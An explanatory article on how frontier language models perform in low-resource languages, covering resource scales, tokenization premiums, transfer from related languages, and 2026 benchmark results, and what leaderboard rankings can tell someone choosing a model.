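# Frontier language models in low-resource languages: performance gaps and the use of benchmark rankings for choosing a model

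## Low-resource languages, benchmarks and leaderboards

Large language models are programs that learn patterns from very large collections of text and use them to answer questions, translate, summarise and write. The most capable general-purpose models at a given date are called frontier models. The text they learn from is spread very unevenly over the world's languages. Mahler, Wang and Weber (2026), in *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence*, report that English accounts for nearly half of all web addresses and a disproportionate share of the high-quality text used to train the leading models. According to the World Bank's August 2026 blog post *How well does AI speak your language?*, the languages of poorer countries have little presence online even when hundreds of millions of people speak them. Models perform worse in languages with little text, and people who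 use those languages have to choose a model from comparisons that mostly concern English.

### What makes a language low-resource

A low-resource language is one with little digital text or labelled data for training and testing models, however many people speak it. Labelled data is text to which people have added the right answers, such as reviews marked positive or negative.

The usual scale for measuring a language's resources comes from Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020), in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*. For about 2,500 languages, they counted the labelled datasets in two large catalogues and, as a measure of plain text, the number of Wikipedia pages. They counted datasets rather than sentences because tasks need different amounts of data. A competitive translation system needed millions of examples, while a question-answering system needed around 100,000.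 When they plotted the two counts against each other, the languages fell into six groups, which became levels 0 to 5. The language counts below come from Arčon, Klemen and colleagues (2026), who reuse the scale in *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages*; the speaker totals come from Joshi and colleagues.

| Level | Digital presence | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
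|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost no text or labelled data | Warlpiri, Bora | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | Some text, almost no labelled data | Cherokee, Greenlandic | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | A small set of labelled datasets | Irish, Zulu | 19 | 0.3 billion |
| 3 | Much text, too little labelled data | Hebrew, Indonesian | 28 | 1.1 billion |
| 4 | Text to rival level 5, less labelled data | Dutch, Korean | 18 | 1.6 billion |
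| 5 | Plenty of both | English, Spanish | 7 | 2.5 billion |

Levels 0 and 1 together include 97% of the languages and a little over a quarter of the speakers. The steps between levels differ in size and in what they measure. Languages at level 2 mainly have more labelled data than those at level 1, while languages at level 3 stand out for how much text they have.

*ABAQUS* (Massoud and Ahmadi, 2026) offers a newer and finer measure than the scale. It scores 8,168 languages from 0 to 100 on six kinds of resource: text collections, models, benchmarks, parallel translations, grammars and dictionaries. About 74% of the languages score below 10, and 3,609 score zero. For languages covered by both measures, the order is mostly the same. Of two languages from different levels, the one at the higher level has the higher score 96.2% of the time. But the levels account for only 61% of the variation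 in scores, and scores within level 0 alone range from 0 to 60, so a user learns rather little about a language's resources from knowing that it is at level 0. The new index records whether resources exist but not how good they are. A language earns credit for appearing on a model's list of languages, however badly the model handles it.

Researchers also disagree about where the "low-resource" category ends. *MLAIRE* (2026), a protocol for testing multilingual search, and *Rethinking what Matters* (2025), a study of how to adapt models to small languages, both end it at level 2. They differ on level 4, which includes Polish and is high-resource in *MLAIRE* but medium-resource in *Rethinking what Matters*. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) places most low-resource languages in levels 0 to 3, a range that can include Hebrew. Many papers use no scale. *The Zeno's Paradox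 of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) examined 150 papers from 2017 to 2023 and found no agreed definition. Lack of data was the most common criterion, but some papers used the number of native speakers, the lack of software tools or a language's weak standing in schools and government. Massoud and Ahmadi found the label, or a similar one, applied to 1,073 languages, some with a few hundred speakers and some with more than a billion. A result for "low-resource languages" in general may therefore come from languages very unlike the one a reader has in mind.

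The number of people who speak a language is a poor guide to how much data it has. Joshi and colleagues open by comparing Dutch and Somali, which by their figures have about 29 million and 18 million native speakers. Dutch had 2 million Wikipedia articles and 69 datasets in the two catalogues, while Somali had 5,500 articles and two datasets. The Somali Wikipedia has since grown to about 14,200 articles, almost exactly as many as the Wikipedia in Faroese, which has some 69,000 native speakers. Oromo, a language of Ethiopia and Kenya at level 1 of the scale, has about 45 million native speakers and fewer than 2,000 articles. Faroese therefore has about one article for every five speakers, compared with one for every 23,000 speakers of Oromo. Irish has about 65,000 articles, although only some 72,000 people in the Republic of Ireland speak it daily outside school.

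Across all the languages for which they had figures, Massoud and Ahmadi found only a moderate correlation between number of speakers and resources (0.46, where 1 would mean that the two orderings match exactly). Basque and Welsh score far above what their populations would suggest, which the researchers attribute to dedicated work by institutions and communities. Malay, with some 250 million speakers by their count, scores 24. Its score is low partly because dataset builders file most material from the Malay-Indonesian continuum under the code for Indonesian, which ranks 11th in the world.

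Wikipedia article counts can overstate how much people have written in a language. The edition in Waray, a Philippine language with about 3.6 million speakers, has more than 1.2 million articles, which makes Waray look like one of the world's better-supplied languages. But software wrote most of those articles, and only about 80 people actively edit the edition.

### The vocabulary of testing

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. Arčon and colleagues built theirs from the World Atlas of Language Structures, in which linguists have recorded grammatical features of 2,660 languages. In one item, the model must choose the size of the English consonant inventory from five options, ranging from small to large, and reply with only its choice. The score is accuracy, the share of items on which the model picks the option recorded in the atlas.

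A leaderboard is a published table that ranks models by their benchmark scores or by users' votes. On the atlas test's very short leaderboard, GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, comes first with an average accuracy of 0.367, ahead of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B (also 2024) with 0.265 and Google's Gemma-3-27B (2025) with 0.246. All three have since had successors. Llama and Gemma are open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download their parameters and run them. Ranking first does not mean that a model performs well. Random guessing would score 0.234, and a program that always gave the most common answer to each question, regardless of which language the question was about, would score 0.539, higher than GPT-4o.

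Leaderboards for smaller languages may include both encoder and decoder models. An encoder model labels text but does not write it. The best-known example is BERT, which Google released in 2018. Someone who wants BERT to sort Irish restaurant reviews into good and bad must first fine-tune it, that is, train it further on reviews that people have already sorted. *Natural language processing for African languages* notes that the multilingual version of BERT was trained on the 104 languages with the most Wikipedia pages, so a language with a small Wikipedia could be left out. A decoder model, such as those in the GPT series, generates text one piece at a time. It can sort the same reviews without fine-tuning, because the user can ask whether a review is good or bad and the model writes the answer.

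Testers often use few-shot evaluation, which means putting a few solved examples in a decoder model's prompt, the text it receives. The prompt might contain four Irish reviews with their labels, then a fifth without a label. Arčon and colleagues gave no examples, so their test was zero-shot. Few-shot and zero-shot scores are not directly comparable, because examples can raise a score merely by making the expected form of the answer clear.

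Language models read and write text in pieces called tokens, and providers bill by the token. A token is often shorter than a word. A common English word like "language" may be a single token, while *føroyskt*, the Faroese name for Faroese, might be split into four: f, ør, oy and skt. The split differs from model to model.

An average across languages can hide a model's weakness in one of them. Suppose a benchmark has 900 questions in English and 100 in Faroese, and a model answers 90% of the English ones and 50% of the Faroese ones correctly. It scores 86% over all 1,000 questions, but 70% on a macro-average, which weights every language equally regardless of how many questions it has. The macro-average shows more of the weakness in Faroese, but in a macro-average over 50 languages, Faroese would again have little effect on the score. Researchers also use "macro" for equal weight among possible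 answers. On the atlas test, GPT-4o drops to 0.228 under macro F1, which counts rare answers as much as common ones.

### Level and order

The complaint that models are bad at a language raises two separate questions. The first is how much lower their scores are than in English, and the second is whether the models rank in the same order. An invented example with three models and two languages shows the difference. The figures are percentages of correct answers, and the last two columns are alternative outcomes for the same language.

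| | English | Irish, if the level falls | Irish, if the order changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 70 | 81 |
| Model B | 86 | 66 | 85 |
| Model C | 82 | 62 | 89 |
| Average of the models | 86 | 66 | 85 |

In the middle column, every model loses 20 points. People who write in Irish get worse results, but they can still use the English leaderboard to choose the best model. In the last column, the average falls by only one point, so a report on AI in Irish would show almost no problem. But the ranking is reversed, and a user who chooses model A for its English score gets a model that scores 8 points lower than model C in Irish.

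A leaderboard that covers both languages does not help this user either. If the models' order changes between English and Irish, all three have a macro-average of 85.5, even though their scores differ by up to 8 points in Irish, the only language the user cares about.

The level of benchmark scores helps users decide whether any model is good enough for the job and how much human checking the output will need. To choose between models, users need only the ranking and the size of the gaps between scores.

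In real results, scores can fall steeply from English to low-resource languages while the ranking of models changes little. In English, on the atlas test, GPT-4o scores 0.698, Llama 0.503 and Gemma 0.392. From a sample of 100 languages, Arčon and colleagues list the ten in which each model scores lowest, and eight languages appear on two of the three lists. In all eight, those two models rank in the same order as in English. GPT-4o beats Gemma by 0.278 to 0.160 in Imonda, a language of Papua New Guinea, and Llama by 0.302 to 0.186 in Wichí, a language of Argentina and Bolivia.

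This is weak evidence about the choice most users face. The questions are in English and concern facts about the grammar of Imonda or Wichí, so a good score does not mean that a model can write either language. GPT-4o also started with a large lead over the other two, and a large lead is less likely to be reversed than a small one. The gap between Llama and Gemma is 0.111 in English but only 0.006 in Mixtec and in Maybrat. With at most 159 questions per language, 0.006 is about one question, so a slightly different test could easily reverse their order.

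Someone who needs a model for Faroese, Irish or Oromo will seldom find a leaderboard that covers the language. Most leaderboards test in English, and those that cover many languages usually omit these three. *MMLU-ProX* (2025), a multiple-choice benchmark in 29 languages, includes Zulu, Wolof and Yoruba but none of the three. Massoud and Ahmadi checked nine multilingual benchmarks and found that only 210 of the 8,168 languages on their list appear in any of them. The broadest of the nine, Flores-200, covers 204 languages but tests only translation. Their count leaves out tests made for a single language or language family, such as ScandEval (now EuroEval), which began with the Scandinavian languages. Where no such test is available, the user has an overall ranking, computed over many languages together or from tests mainly in English, and has to guess whether it holds for the language they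 need.

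## Why models do worse in languages with little text

Whether an overall ranking holds for Faroese or Oromo depends partly on why models do badly in those languages. A cause that affects every model equally lowers all the scores but does not change the ranking. Other causes depend on a developer's decisions, such as which web pages to keep or which languages to hire annotators for, and these can change the ranking. Developers rarely publish the mix of languages they train on, so outsiders mostly have to infer the causes by comparing scores with public counts of text in each language.

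### Share of the training text

During training, a language model predicts each next token of a text, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters after each prediction. A word that occurs only five times in the training text therefore leads to only five adjustments. When there is little text in a language, the model also learns little about local affairs.

Much of the training text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *The Tokenizer Tax* (tianpan.co, 2026) reports that about 46% of it is in English, close to the World Bank's figure for web addresses. Some languages are missing from the archive altogether, including Asturian, which is spoken in northern Spain.

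On several benchmarks, scores rise with the amount of text available in a language. On the atlas test of grammatical facts, Arčon and colleagues found that the size of a language's Wikipedia and the availability of text collections predicted accuracy better than its region, family or social situation. But the questions were in English, so the correlation with Wikipedia size may arise only because linguists and hobbyists have written more in English about languages with large Wikipedias.

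MultiBLiMP, a 2025 benchmark that Arčon and colleagues summarise, tests grammar more directly. It measures whether a model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair that differs in one point of agreement, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks" in English. In tests of 42 models across 101 languages, accuracy correlated strongly with how often a language appears in Common Crawl. Larger models consistently beat smaller ones, but even their scores dropped sharply in low-resource languages.

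*ChiKhaPo* (Chang and Bafna, 2025) is the widest test, covering 2,746 languages. It had models translate single words to and from English. Scores rose roughly logarithmically with the number of Wikipedia documents in a language. On a logarithmic curve, each tenfold increase in documents adds the same number of points. Most low-resource languages scored far below high-resource ones, scores climbed steeply in the middle of the range, and more text brought little further gain at the top. The six models tested were open-weight ones from 2024 or earlier with at most 13 billion parameters, so current frontier models may well score higher.

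The flat top of the curve may explain why models differ more from one another in smaller languages. If one developer has collected three times as much text in a language as another, the difference could change scores by several points in Irish but would hardly show in English, where both have plenty. Such differences are also more likely to arise by accident in a small language, because a filter that mistakes Faroese pages for badly written Danish could remove most of the available Faroese text. This is an inference from the shape of the curve, and to test it on frontier models, researchers would need to know how much Irish or Faroese text each developer used.

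Wikipedia size is also only a stand-in for the amount of training text, and languages with larger Wikipedias tend to have other advantages. Chang and Bafna trained a decision tree, a simple prediction program, to estimate a language's score from the model, the script, the language family and other features. The three most informative features were the direction of translation, whether the model officially supported the language, and the language's resource level, so a developer's decision to cover a language matters as well as the amount of text.

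### Tokenization

Before training a model, its developer builds a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. The usual method is byte-pair encoding, which *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes step by step. Byte-pair encoding starts with a list of single characters. It then finds the two pieces that most often appear side by side in a sample of text, adds the joined pair to the list as a new piece, and repeats this until the list reaches its planned size.

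Suppose a tiny sample contains the English word *the* 90 times and the Faroese word *tað* ("it") 10 times. The program joins *t* and *h* first because the pair occurs 90 times, and then joins *th* and *e* into *the*. It forms *ta* and *tað* later because they occur only 10 times each. If the list has room for just two new pieces, *the* takes one token and *tað* takes three.

Real lists are much longer, but English fills a large part of them for the same reason. GPT-6.1's list has about 200,000 pieces. *The Nordic token tax* (Silfverström, 2026) found that *meeting* is one of them, while its Swedish translation, *mötet*, becomes two tokens, *mö* and *tet*.

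Text in other scripts can need many more tokens. Computers store an English letter as one byte but an Amharic or Malayalam character as three, and many tokenizers start from bytes instead of characters. If the sample used to build the tokenizer contained little Amharic, the tokenizer may never have joined those bytes into a single token. According to a teaching page from the University of New Mexico, uncommon characters take two or three tokens each, so one Amharic character can take as many tokens as three common English words.

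CLEAR, a research coalition concerned with fairness between languages in AI, gives the example of a sentence that takes 13 tokens in English, 26 in Malayalam and 78 in Amharic. The table shows how such differences affect cost and the amount of text a model can take in at once, assuming an invented price of $5 per million tokens and a limit of 128,000 tokens.

| | English | Malayalam | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|
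| Tokens for the sentence | 13 | 26 | 78 |
| Price of processing it a million times | $65 | $130 | $390 |
| Copies that fit into 128,000 tokens | 9,846 | 4,923 | 1,641 |
| Copies in a billion tokens of training text | 77 million | 38 million | 13 million |

Researchers call the ratio of a text's token count to that of its English version the token premium. In CLEAR's sentence, the premium is 2 for Malayalam and 6 for Amharic. The Amharic figure seems fairly typical. Camara (2026), in *Inherited Weights*, counted tokens in 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, in 31 languages and with seven tokenizers from 2023 and 2024. The premium for Amharic reached 10 with older tokenizers and was still 6.8 with the newest commercial one. When CLEAR widened its comparison to 200 languages, token use differed by a factor of up to 17 within a single model, according to a Chinese news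 report on the study (IT之家, *新研究称AI模型使用成本受不同语种影响，Token消耗量最高可相差17倍*, 2026).

The premium depends on the model as well as the language. In November 2026, Silfverström, a co-founder of the company Klang, sent the same 3,000 sentences to twelve of the newest models and recorded how many tokens each provider billed. Depending on the model, Swedish took between 32% and 68% more tokens than English, and Finnish took up to twice as many. A model with a lower price per token can therefore cost more to use. If one model charges $4 per million tokens and has a premium of 6 for Amharic, and another charges $5 with a premium of 4, then a text that takes a million tokens in English costs $24 in Amharic with the first model and $20 with the second.

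Longer token sequences also slow down answers and use up the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. In the IT之家 report, Pratyush Choudhury of the Indian venture fund Activate gives the example of an AI tutor, which needs a record of a pupil's past mistakes and lessons. In a language that needs many more tokens for the same text, that record soon fills the window, and the teaching gets worse.

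The extra tokens matter more in languages the model knows badly, because a user may want to put more help into the prompt. LingGym, a 2025 benchmark that Arčon and colleagues describe, tested models on filling in missing words in 18 low-resource languages. The models scored only slightly above chance without grammatical hints, and all of them improved with hints. A short grammar and a word list take up several times as much of the context window if most of their text is in a language with a high token premium.

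The effect on learning is harder to establish. *Tokenization is Killing our Multilingual LLM Dream*, a post on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, argues that a model needs less data when the tokens represent a language well. If an English word is a single token, everything the model learns about the word attaches to that token, but if an Amharic word is split into a dozen fragments of characters, the model first has to learn from less text which fragments belong together. A high premium also makes the training data look larger than it is. In CLEAR's example, a billion tokens of Amharic hold as much content as 167 million tokens of English.

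In *The Token Tax* (2025), Lundin, Zhang and colleagues tested ten models on exam questions in 16 African languages. Every model was less accurate in languages that needed more tokens per word, in all five subjects. This fits the argument about learning but does not prove it, because a language that was rare in the tokenizer's sample was probably also rare in the model's training text, and either could have lowered the score.

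The same tests suggest that a poor split does not set a fixed limit on accuracy. In the hardest subject, African languages trailed English by about 25 points with ordinary models, but by only 12 to 14 points with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. This extra work begins after the tokenizer has split the question, so it does not change the split.

Lundin and colleagues also calculate that twice as many tokens mean four times the training cost. That figure is better read as an upper limit, because only the computation that relates each token to the others grows with the square of a text's length. The rest grows in proportion to the length. Even if the cost only doubles, a developer with a fixed budget has a reason to include less text in a language that needs more tokens.

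More balanced training text would reduce token premiums but not remove them. In *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained about 7,000 tokenizers for 97 languages, each on a single language. Even when the amount of text, its content and the size of the token list were the same, some languages needed many more tokens than others. The researchers reduced these differences by choosing a suitable list size for each language and by letting tokens run across the spaces between words. Two developers with identical training text could therefore have different premiums because they built their tokenizers differently.

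### Transfer from related languages

A model uses the same parameters for all its languages, so what it learns from one can help with another. *ChiKhaPo* includes a test sentence in Occitan, a language of southern France: *Los trabalhadors devon sovent obtenir l'aprobacion de sos superiors.* A reader who knows French and Spanish but no Occitan can nearly understand it, because *trabalhadors* resembles Spanish *trabajadores* and *sovent* resembles French *souvent*. The model correctly translated the sentence as "Workers often need to obtain their superiors' approval". The scoring program credited it with seven of the nine Occitan words.

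This kind of transfer helps most when the languages share an alphabet and much of their vocabulary, and when the model was trained on plenty of text in the larger language. CLEAR found that Asturian, though absent from Common Crawl, has lower token counts because it uses the Latin alphabet and is related to languages such as Italian. A shared spelling system may be enough for part of the benefit. Camara tested a tokenizer built from Portuguese on 13 languages of poorer countries that use the Latin alphabet. It had a lower premium than any of the global tokenizers for 11 of them, and the reduction was about 24% for Guarani and Quechua, which are not related to Portuguese. However, lower token counts do not show that a model understands these languages any better.

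When a model has to write the smaller language, the resemblance can mislead it. A model can understand the Occitan *sovent* by noticing its likeness to the French *souvent*, but to write Occitan it has to avoid the French word, which it has seen far more often. In another *ChiKhaPo* example, a model asked for the Basque word for "win" answered *ganar*, which is Spanish. Basque is unrelated to Spanish, but the two languages share a territory and an alphabet, and their texts often appear on the same websites. A user who does not read Basque could easily miss such an error.

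Chang and Bafna found that every model they tested scored higher when translating into English than out of it. Interference from larger languages may be part of the reason, though any model will also write English more easily because it was trained on more English than any other language. They also found consistently higher scores for Indo-European languages than for other families, including the Austronesian languages and the Atlantic-Congo languages of Africa. Transfer from English, Spanish and Russian to related languages could explain this, but Indo-European languages also tend to have more text of their own.

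Transfer could change how models rank because developers collect different amounts of text in the larger related languages. A model trained on a lot of Danish and Icelandic has learned more that applies to Faroese than one trained mainly on English and Chinese, even if both were trained on equally little Faroese. The first model might understand Faroese better but also mix more Danish into its writing, which a ranking based on a reading test would not show.

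### Training after the main run

After the main training run, a model can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers therefore train it further on example requests with good answers, and on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. This step takes far less text than the main run, but it needs people who can write and judge answers in each language. Developers often concentrate on a few languages. A model may therefore learn a fair amount of Irish from its training text but still answer an Irish question in English, or ignore part of the request.

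The later training may even damage what a model learned before. According to the summary by Arčon and colleagues, the MultiBLiMP results suggest that grammatical competence can deteriorate at this stage. A likely reason is that the developer adjusts the parameters to suit English answers, and nothing in the new examples helps the model retain its Irish or Zulu. The amount of damage would depend on each developer's examples, so two models with equal skill after the main run could differ after the later training.

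Training a model on instructions in many languages seems to help, although the effect is hard to isolate. In *ChiKhaPo*, the best model on five of the eight subtasks was aya-101, which its developer had trained on instructions in 101 languages. But aya-101 was also the largest of the six models and the only one with separate parts for reading the input and writing the output. Chang and Bafna name all three as possible reasons for its lead. To isolate the effect of the training, someone would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the instructions in 101 languages and one without.

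A developer's list of supported languages roughly indicates which languages have received this work. Castillo Parra and Dawson report in *AI Is Rewriting the Internet. But in Whose Language?* that ChatGPT officially supports 59 of the world's roughly 7,100 living languages. The list does not show how much work went into each one.

A developer may also focus on one language, as OpenAI did with Icelandic in its cooperation with Iceland. Such a project can make one company's models better in that language than competitors that beat them in other languages. Open data, by contrast, is available to every developer. In India, the RESPIN project of the Indian Institute of Science and the speech company Navana.ai has collected texts and recordings from native speakers of 38 dialects, with funding from the Gates Foundation. If all the major developers used a collection like this, it would probably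 improve their models more than it changed their ranking.

Smaller firms often fine-tune an existing open-weight model for their own language. Camara argues that the fine-tuned model inherits its vocabulary and most of its knowledge from the original. If the original needs 6.8 times as many tokens for a request in Amharic as for one in English, fine-tuning may help it follow Amharic instructions better, but it will still need as many tokens unless the firm also replaces the tokenizer.

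Of these causes, outsiders can directly measure only token counts on a closed frontier model, because the provider has to state them on the bill. They have to infer the others from scores, and they can't tell from a low score in Irish whether the developer collected too little Irish text or hired no Irish speakers to judge the answers.

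## How far frontier models differ in low-resource languages

Five sets of results from 2026 cover both leading models and low-resource languages. In each, the important figures are the drop in performance from English or other high-resource languages and the spread between models in low-resource languages. Both figures vary across the five sets, largely because the tasks differ. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, so the results are better evidence of the size and pattern of the differences than of which model to choose today.

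### Translation through a chain of languages

The widest gaps come from a test in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, April 2026). The model translates an English text through four languages and back into English, translating its own output at each step. The African chain goes through Swahili, Arabic, Hausa and Amharic, in that order. An LLM judge, a language model that grades other models' answers, then compares the final English text with the original. The test needs no reference translation, and the judge needs to understand only English.

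The benchmark, *Lost in Translation*, sends 200 texts through eight such chains. Three chains use well-resourced languages, such as Japanese, Korean, Chinese and Russian. Three more, including one through Icelandic and Lithuanian, count as medium-resource. The two low-resource chains are the African one and a South American one, which runs through Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish and Guarani.

The judge, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, graded the results in several ways. The simplest was a score from 0 to 100 for each returned text. For the stricter main measure, it deducted 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one, such as an invented statement. A text passes if it keeps at least 80 points, so a single critical error fails it. The table gives both measures for five of the 22 model versions tested. "Thinking" marks the versions that ran as reasoning models.

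| Model | Judge's score, high-resource | Judge's score, low-resource | Texts that pass, high-resource | Texts that pass, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.0 | 79.4 | 97.0% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, thinking | 90.8 | 64.4 | 89.5% | 28.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 90.4 | 56.1 | 89.0% | 32.0% |
| GLM-5, thinking | 90.5 | 54.1 | 89.8% | 18.8% |
| Kimi K2, thinking | 88.1 | 32.6 | 84.0% | 2.8% |

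On the judge's score, the five models look nearly interchangeable in the high-resource chains but differ widely in the low-resource ones. Google's Gemini 3 Flash leads Qwen3.5 by 2 points in the high-resource chains and by 15 in the low-resource ones. Its lead over Kimi K2 grows from 5 points to 47.

Part of this spread arises because differences between models compound over the five translations. Suppose one model has a 90% chance of getting a text safely through each translation, and another has an 80% chance. Then 59% of the first model's texts get through all five, compared with 33% of the second's. These figures are close to the pass rates of Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 4, respectively. A user who needs only one translation would see the smaller difference, between 90% and 80%.

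It is also impossible to tell from a chain's score which language caused the errors. A model that writes good Hausa and poor Amharic gets the same low score as one with the opposite weakness. The runners-up also rank in different orders in the two low-resource chains. Gemma 4 passes 60% of texts in the African chain and 4% in the South American one, while Qwen3.5 passes 41% and 15%.

Turning thinking on or off can matter as much as the choice of model. In the low-resource chains, GLM-5 passes 18.8% of texts with thinking and 1.0% without it, while in the high-resource chains the gap is only 9 points. Gemma 4, however, does slightly worse with thinking.

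Gemini 3 Flash was the only closed model in the test, so its 15-point lead is over open-weight models. The result does not show how it compares with models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Schoolwork in Southeast Asian languages

*DEEPSEA* (Han, Mishra and colleagues, October 2026) tested several closed models and found much smaller gaps. It used existing benchmarks in 12 Southeast Asian languages, with professional translators supplying any missing versions. It classes Thai, Indonesian, Vietnamese and Filipino as high-resource, and Burmese, Khmer, Lao, Malay, Javanese, Sundanese, Cebuano and Ilocano as low-resource. The tasks are school maths, school science, questions about a text, summaries, and translation from English.

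The table shows three of the tasks. The maths score is the percentage of correct answers. The reading score measures how much the wording of the answer overlaps with that of the expected answer. The translation score comes from MetricX-24, a program that estimates how serious the errors are, so a lower score is better.

| Model | Maths, English | Maths, low-resource | Reading, English | Reading, low-resource | Translation errors, high-resource | Translation errors, low-resource |
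|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.2 | 96.4 | 87.9 | 81.7 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.8 | 95.4 | 87.1 | 80.3 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.4 | 92.8 | 73.8 | 65.8 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 96.0 | 83.6 | 85.5 | 73.9 | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.6 | 38.8 | 71.1 | 37.2 | 5.9 | 14.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.2 | 36.2 | 71.9 | 37.9 | 8.2 | 17.6 |

In maths, Gemini 3.7 Flash scores 2.8 points lower in the low-resource languages than in English, and Qwen2.5 scores 57 points lower. The three closed models in the table differ by at most 2.8 points in English maths and 3.6 points in the low-resource languages, so a user would lose little by picking any of them for this task.

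Reading is the exception, but the cause seems to have little to do with language, since GPT-5.6 Luna is 14 points behind Gemini even in English. Han and colleagues found that Luna often paraphrased the answer when the prompt required an exact quotation, and the scoring program penalised the different wording.

The models with steep drops are small open-weight models from 2024 and 2025, while the closed models are newer and probably much larger, so the table does not show that open-weight models in general are weak in Lao or Burmese. Gemma 3 27B, the largest general-purpose open-weight model in the main comparison, loses 12 points in maths, while the two small ones lose about 50 or more. SEA-LION, an open-weight model adapted for Southeast Asia, does about as well as Gemma, scoring 83.8 for maths in low-resource languages.

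A model can also do worse in a particular language than its group average suggests. Gemma 3 27B averages 83.6 in maths across the low-resource languages but scores 68.8 in Ilocano, a language of the northern Philippines. Its translation score in Ilocano is 9.2, compared with a group average of 6.1. Gemini 3 Flash, an older model from the same family as the leader, scores above 92 in maths in all 12 languages.

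Han and colleagues did the study at Google, whose model ranks first. Errors in the translated questions could also make a drop look larger than it is, though they can't have added much to a drop of only 3 points.

### Do maths tests measure language?

Skorobogat and colleagues argue that popular multilingual benchmarks mostly rank models by reasoning and factual knowledge, whatever language the questions are in. If that is true of the maths test, a user can learn little about the models' language ability from their near-equal scores.

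Their evidence comes from three open-weight models, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Qwen3-235B, each with and without thinking. They ranked these six versions on two benchmarks. MT-AIME24 consists of competition maths problems translated from English, and INCLUDE consists of local-language multiple-choice questions about regional knowledge. They then compared the results with those from LMArena, where users see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one.

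A rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are, from 1 for identical to −1 for reversed. The ranking of models on MT-AIME24 had a correlation of −0.09 with the ranking from users' votes, but 0.94 with the ranking on an English maths test. For INCLUDE, the correlations were −0.26 with users' votes and 0.83 with an English knowledge test. The ranking on round-trip translation had a correlation of 0.94 with users' votes. Letting models think before answering explains most of the mismatch, because it raised maths scores by more than 20 points without making users like the answers more.

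Skorobogat and colleagues also examined the wrong answers. On MT-AIME24, every mistake Qwen3-235B made in French, Russian and Thai came from faulty reasoning rather than from misunderstanding the question. On INCLUDE, more than 96% of its mistakes in Bengali and Chinese came from gaps in factual knowledge.

This is a fair warning about well-resourced languages, but it rests on only six versions. With so few, a rank correlation of 0.94 means that the two rankings differ only in the order of two adjacent versions, and −0.26 can't be distinguished from no correlation. The users' votes covered Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Spanish, and for that comparison the texts went through only one language at a time. The agreement with users therefore doesn't show that results from the long chains through Hausa or Quechua match what speakers of those languages prefer.

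In *DEEPSEA*, Qwen2.5 gets 93.2% of the maths problems right in English and 36.2% in the low-resource languages. The problems are the same, so the 57-point gap must come from the language. A maths test measures language ability well enough while a model struggles to read the question or reason in that language. Once the model can do both, the test measures little except maths, and the closed models seem to have reached that point in Southeast Asian languages.

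*Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation* (2026) found, across 14 models and nine benchmarks, that translation quality was a good indicator of success on other tasks. For Microsoft's Phi-4, for example, the median correlations were between 0.87 and 0.91, depending on the measure of translation quality. This is compatible with Skorobogat and colleagues' findings if, as seems likely, the correlation for a single model compares that model's languages with one another. A model's reasoning ability is the same in every language, so differences between its scores reflect its command of each language. Two models also differ in reasoning, and that difference can outweigh the one in language. A user can therefore learn from a maths benchmark that a model is weaker in Khmer than in Thai, but not which of two strong models writes better Khmer.

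Round-trip translation can hide errors, a long-known weakness, because a model can write bad Amharic and still recover the meaning when translating back, and the judge never sees the Amharic. Skorobogat and colleagues checked this with 60 extra sentences full of idioms, ambiguous words and changes of tone. The models ranked in nearly the same order as before, with a rank correlation of 0.95. But they scored the extra sentences by round trip too, so the check would miss any error that disappears on the way back. More reassuringly, when they read the translations, they found that strong models often carried awkward phrasing into the next language instead of repairing it.

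### Spread among the leading models

Sahara, a leaderboard run by the UBC NLP research group at the University of British Columbia, lets readers compare how well closed models from rival companies perform in African languages. It lists no English scores, so it does not show how much worse each model performs in those languages than in English.

In March 2026, Gemini 3 Pro led with 55.7, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 51.9 and GPT-5 with 50.0. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 40.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 37.1. Two open-weight models, Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 3 27B, scored 29.2 and 28.1. All of these models came out in 2025. The gap of almost 19 points between Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 is several times the largest difference between closed models on the Southeast Asian maths test.

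Each total is the average of four component scores, and the gap between models varies greatly by component. On one component, Gemini 3 Pro scores 73.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 38.9 and Gemma 3 scores 16.5. On another, the highest score is only 18.2. Models with similar totals can also differ widely on individual components. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are 0.2 points apart overall, but Gemini is 12 points ahead on one component and Claude is 10 points ahead on another.

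Two newer models score below the ones they replaced. GPT-5.1 scores 48.3, compared with 50.0 for GPT-5, and is lower on all four components. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is 3.7 points below Claude Sonnet 4, with lower scores on three components and a slightly higher one on the fourth. The leaderboard doesn't include an explanation. The later stages of training may have reduced the newer models' ability in African languages, or the models may have phrased correct answers in a form that the scoring program rejects, as GPT-5.6 Luna did in the reading test. GPT-5.1's 1.7-point drop could also be chance. Whatever the cause, someone running a service in Hausa or Yoruba has reason to test a new version before switching to it.

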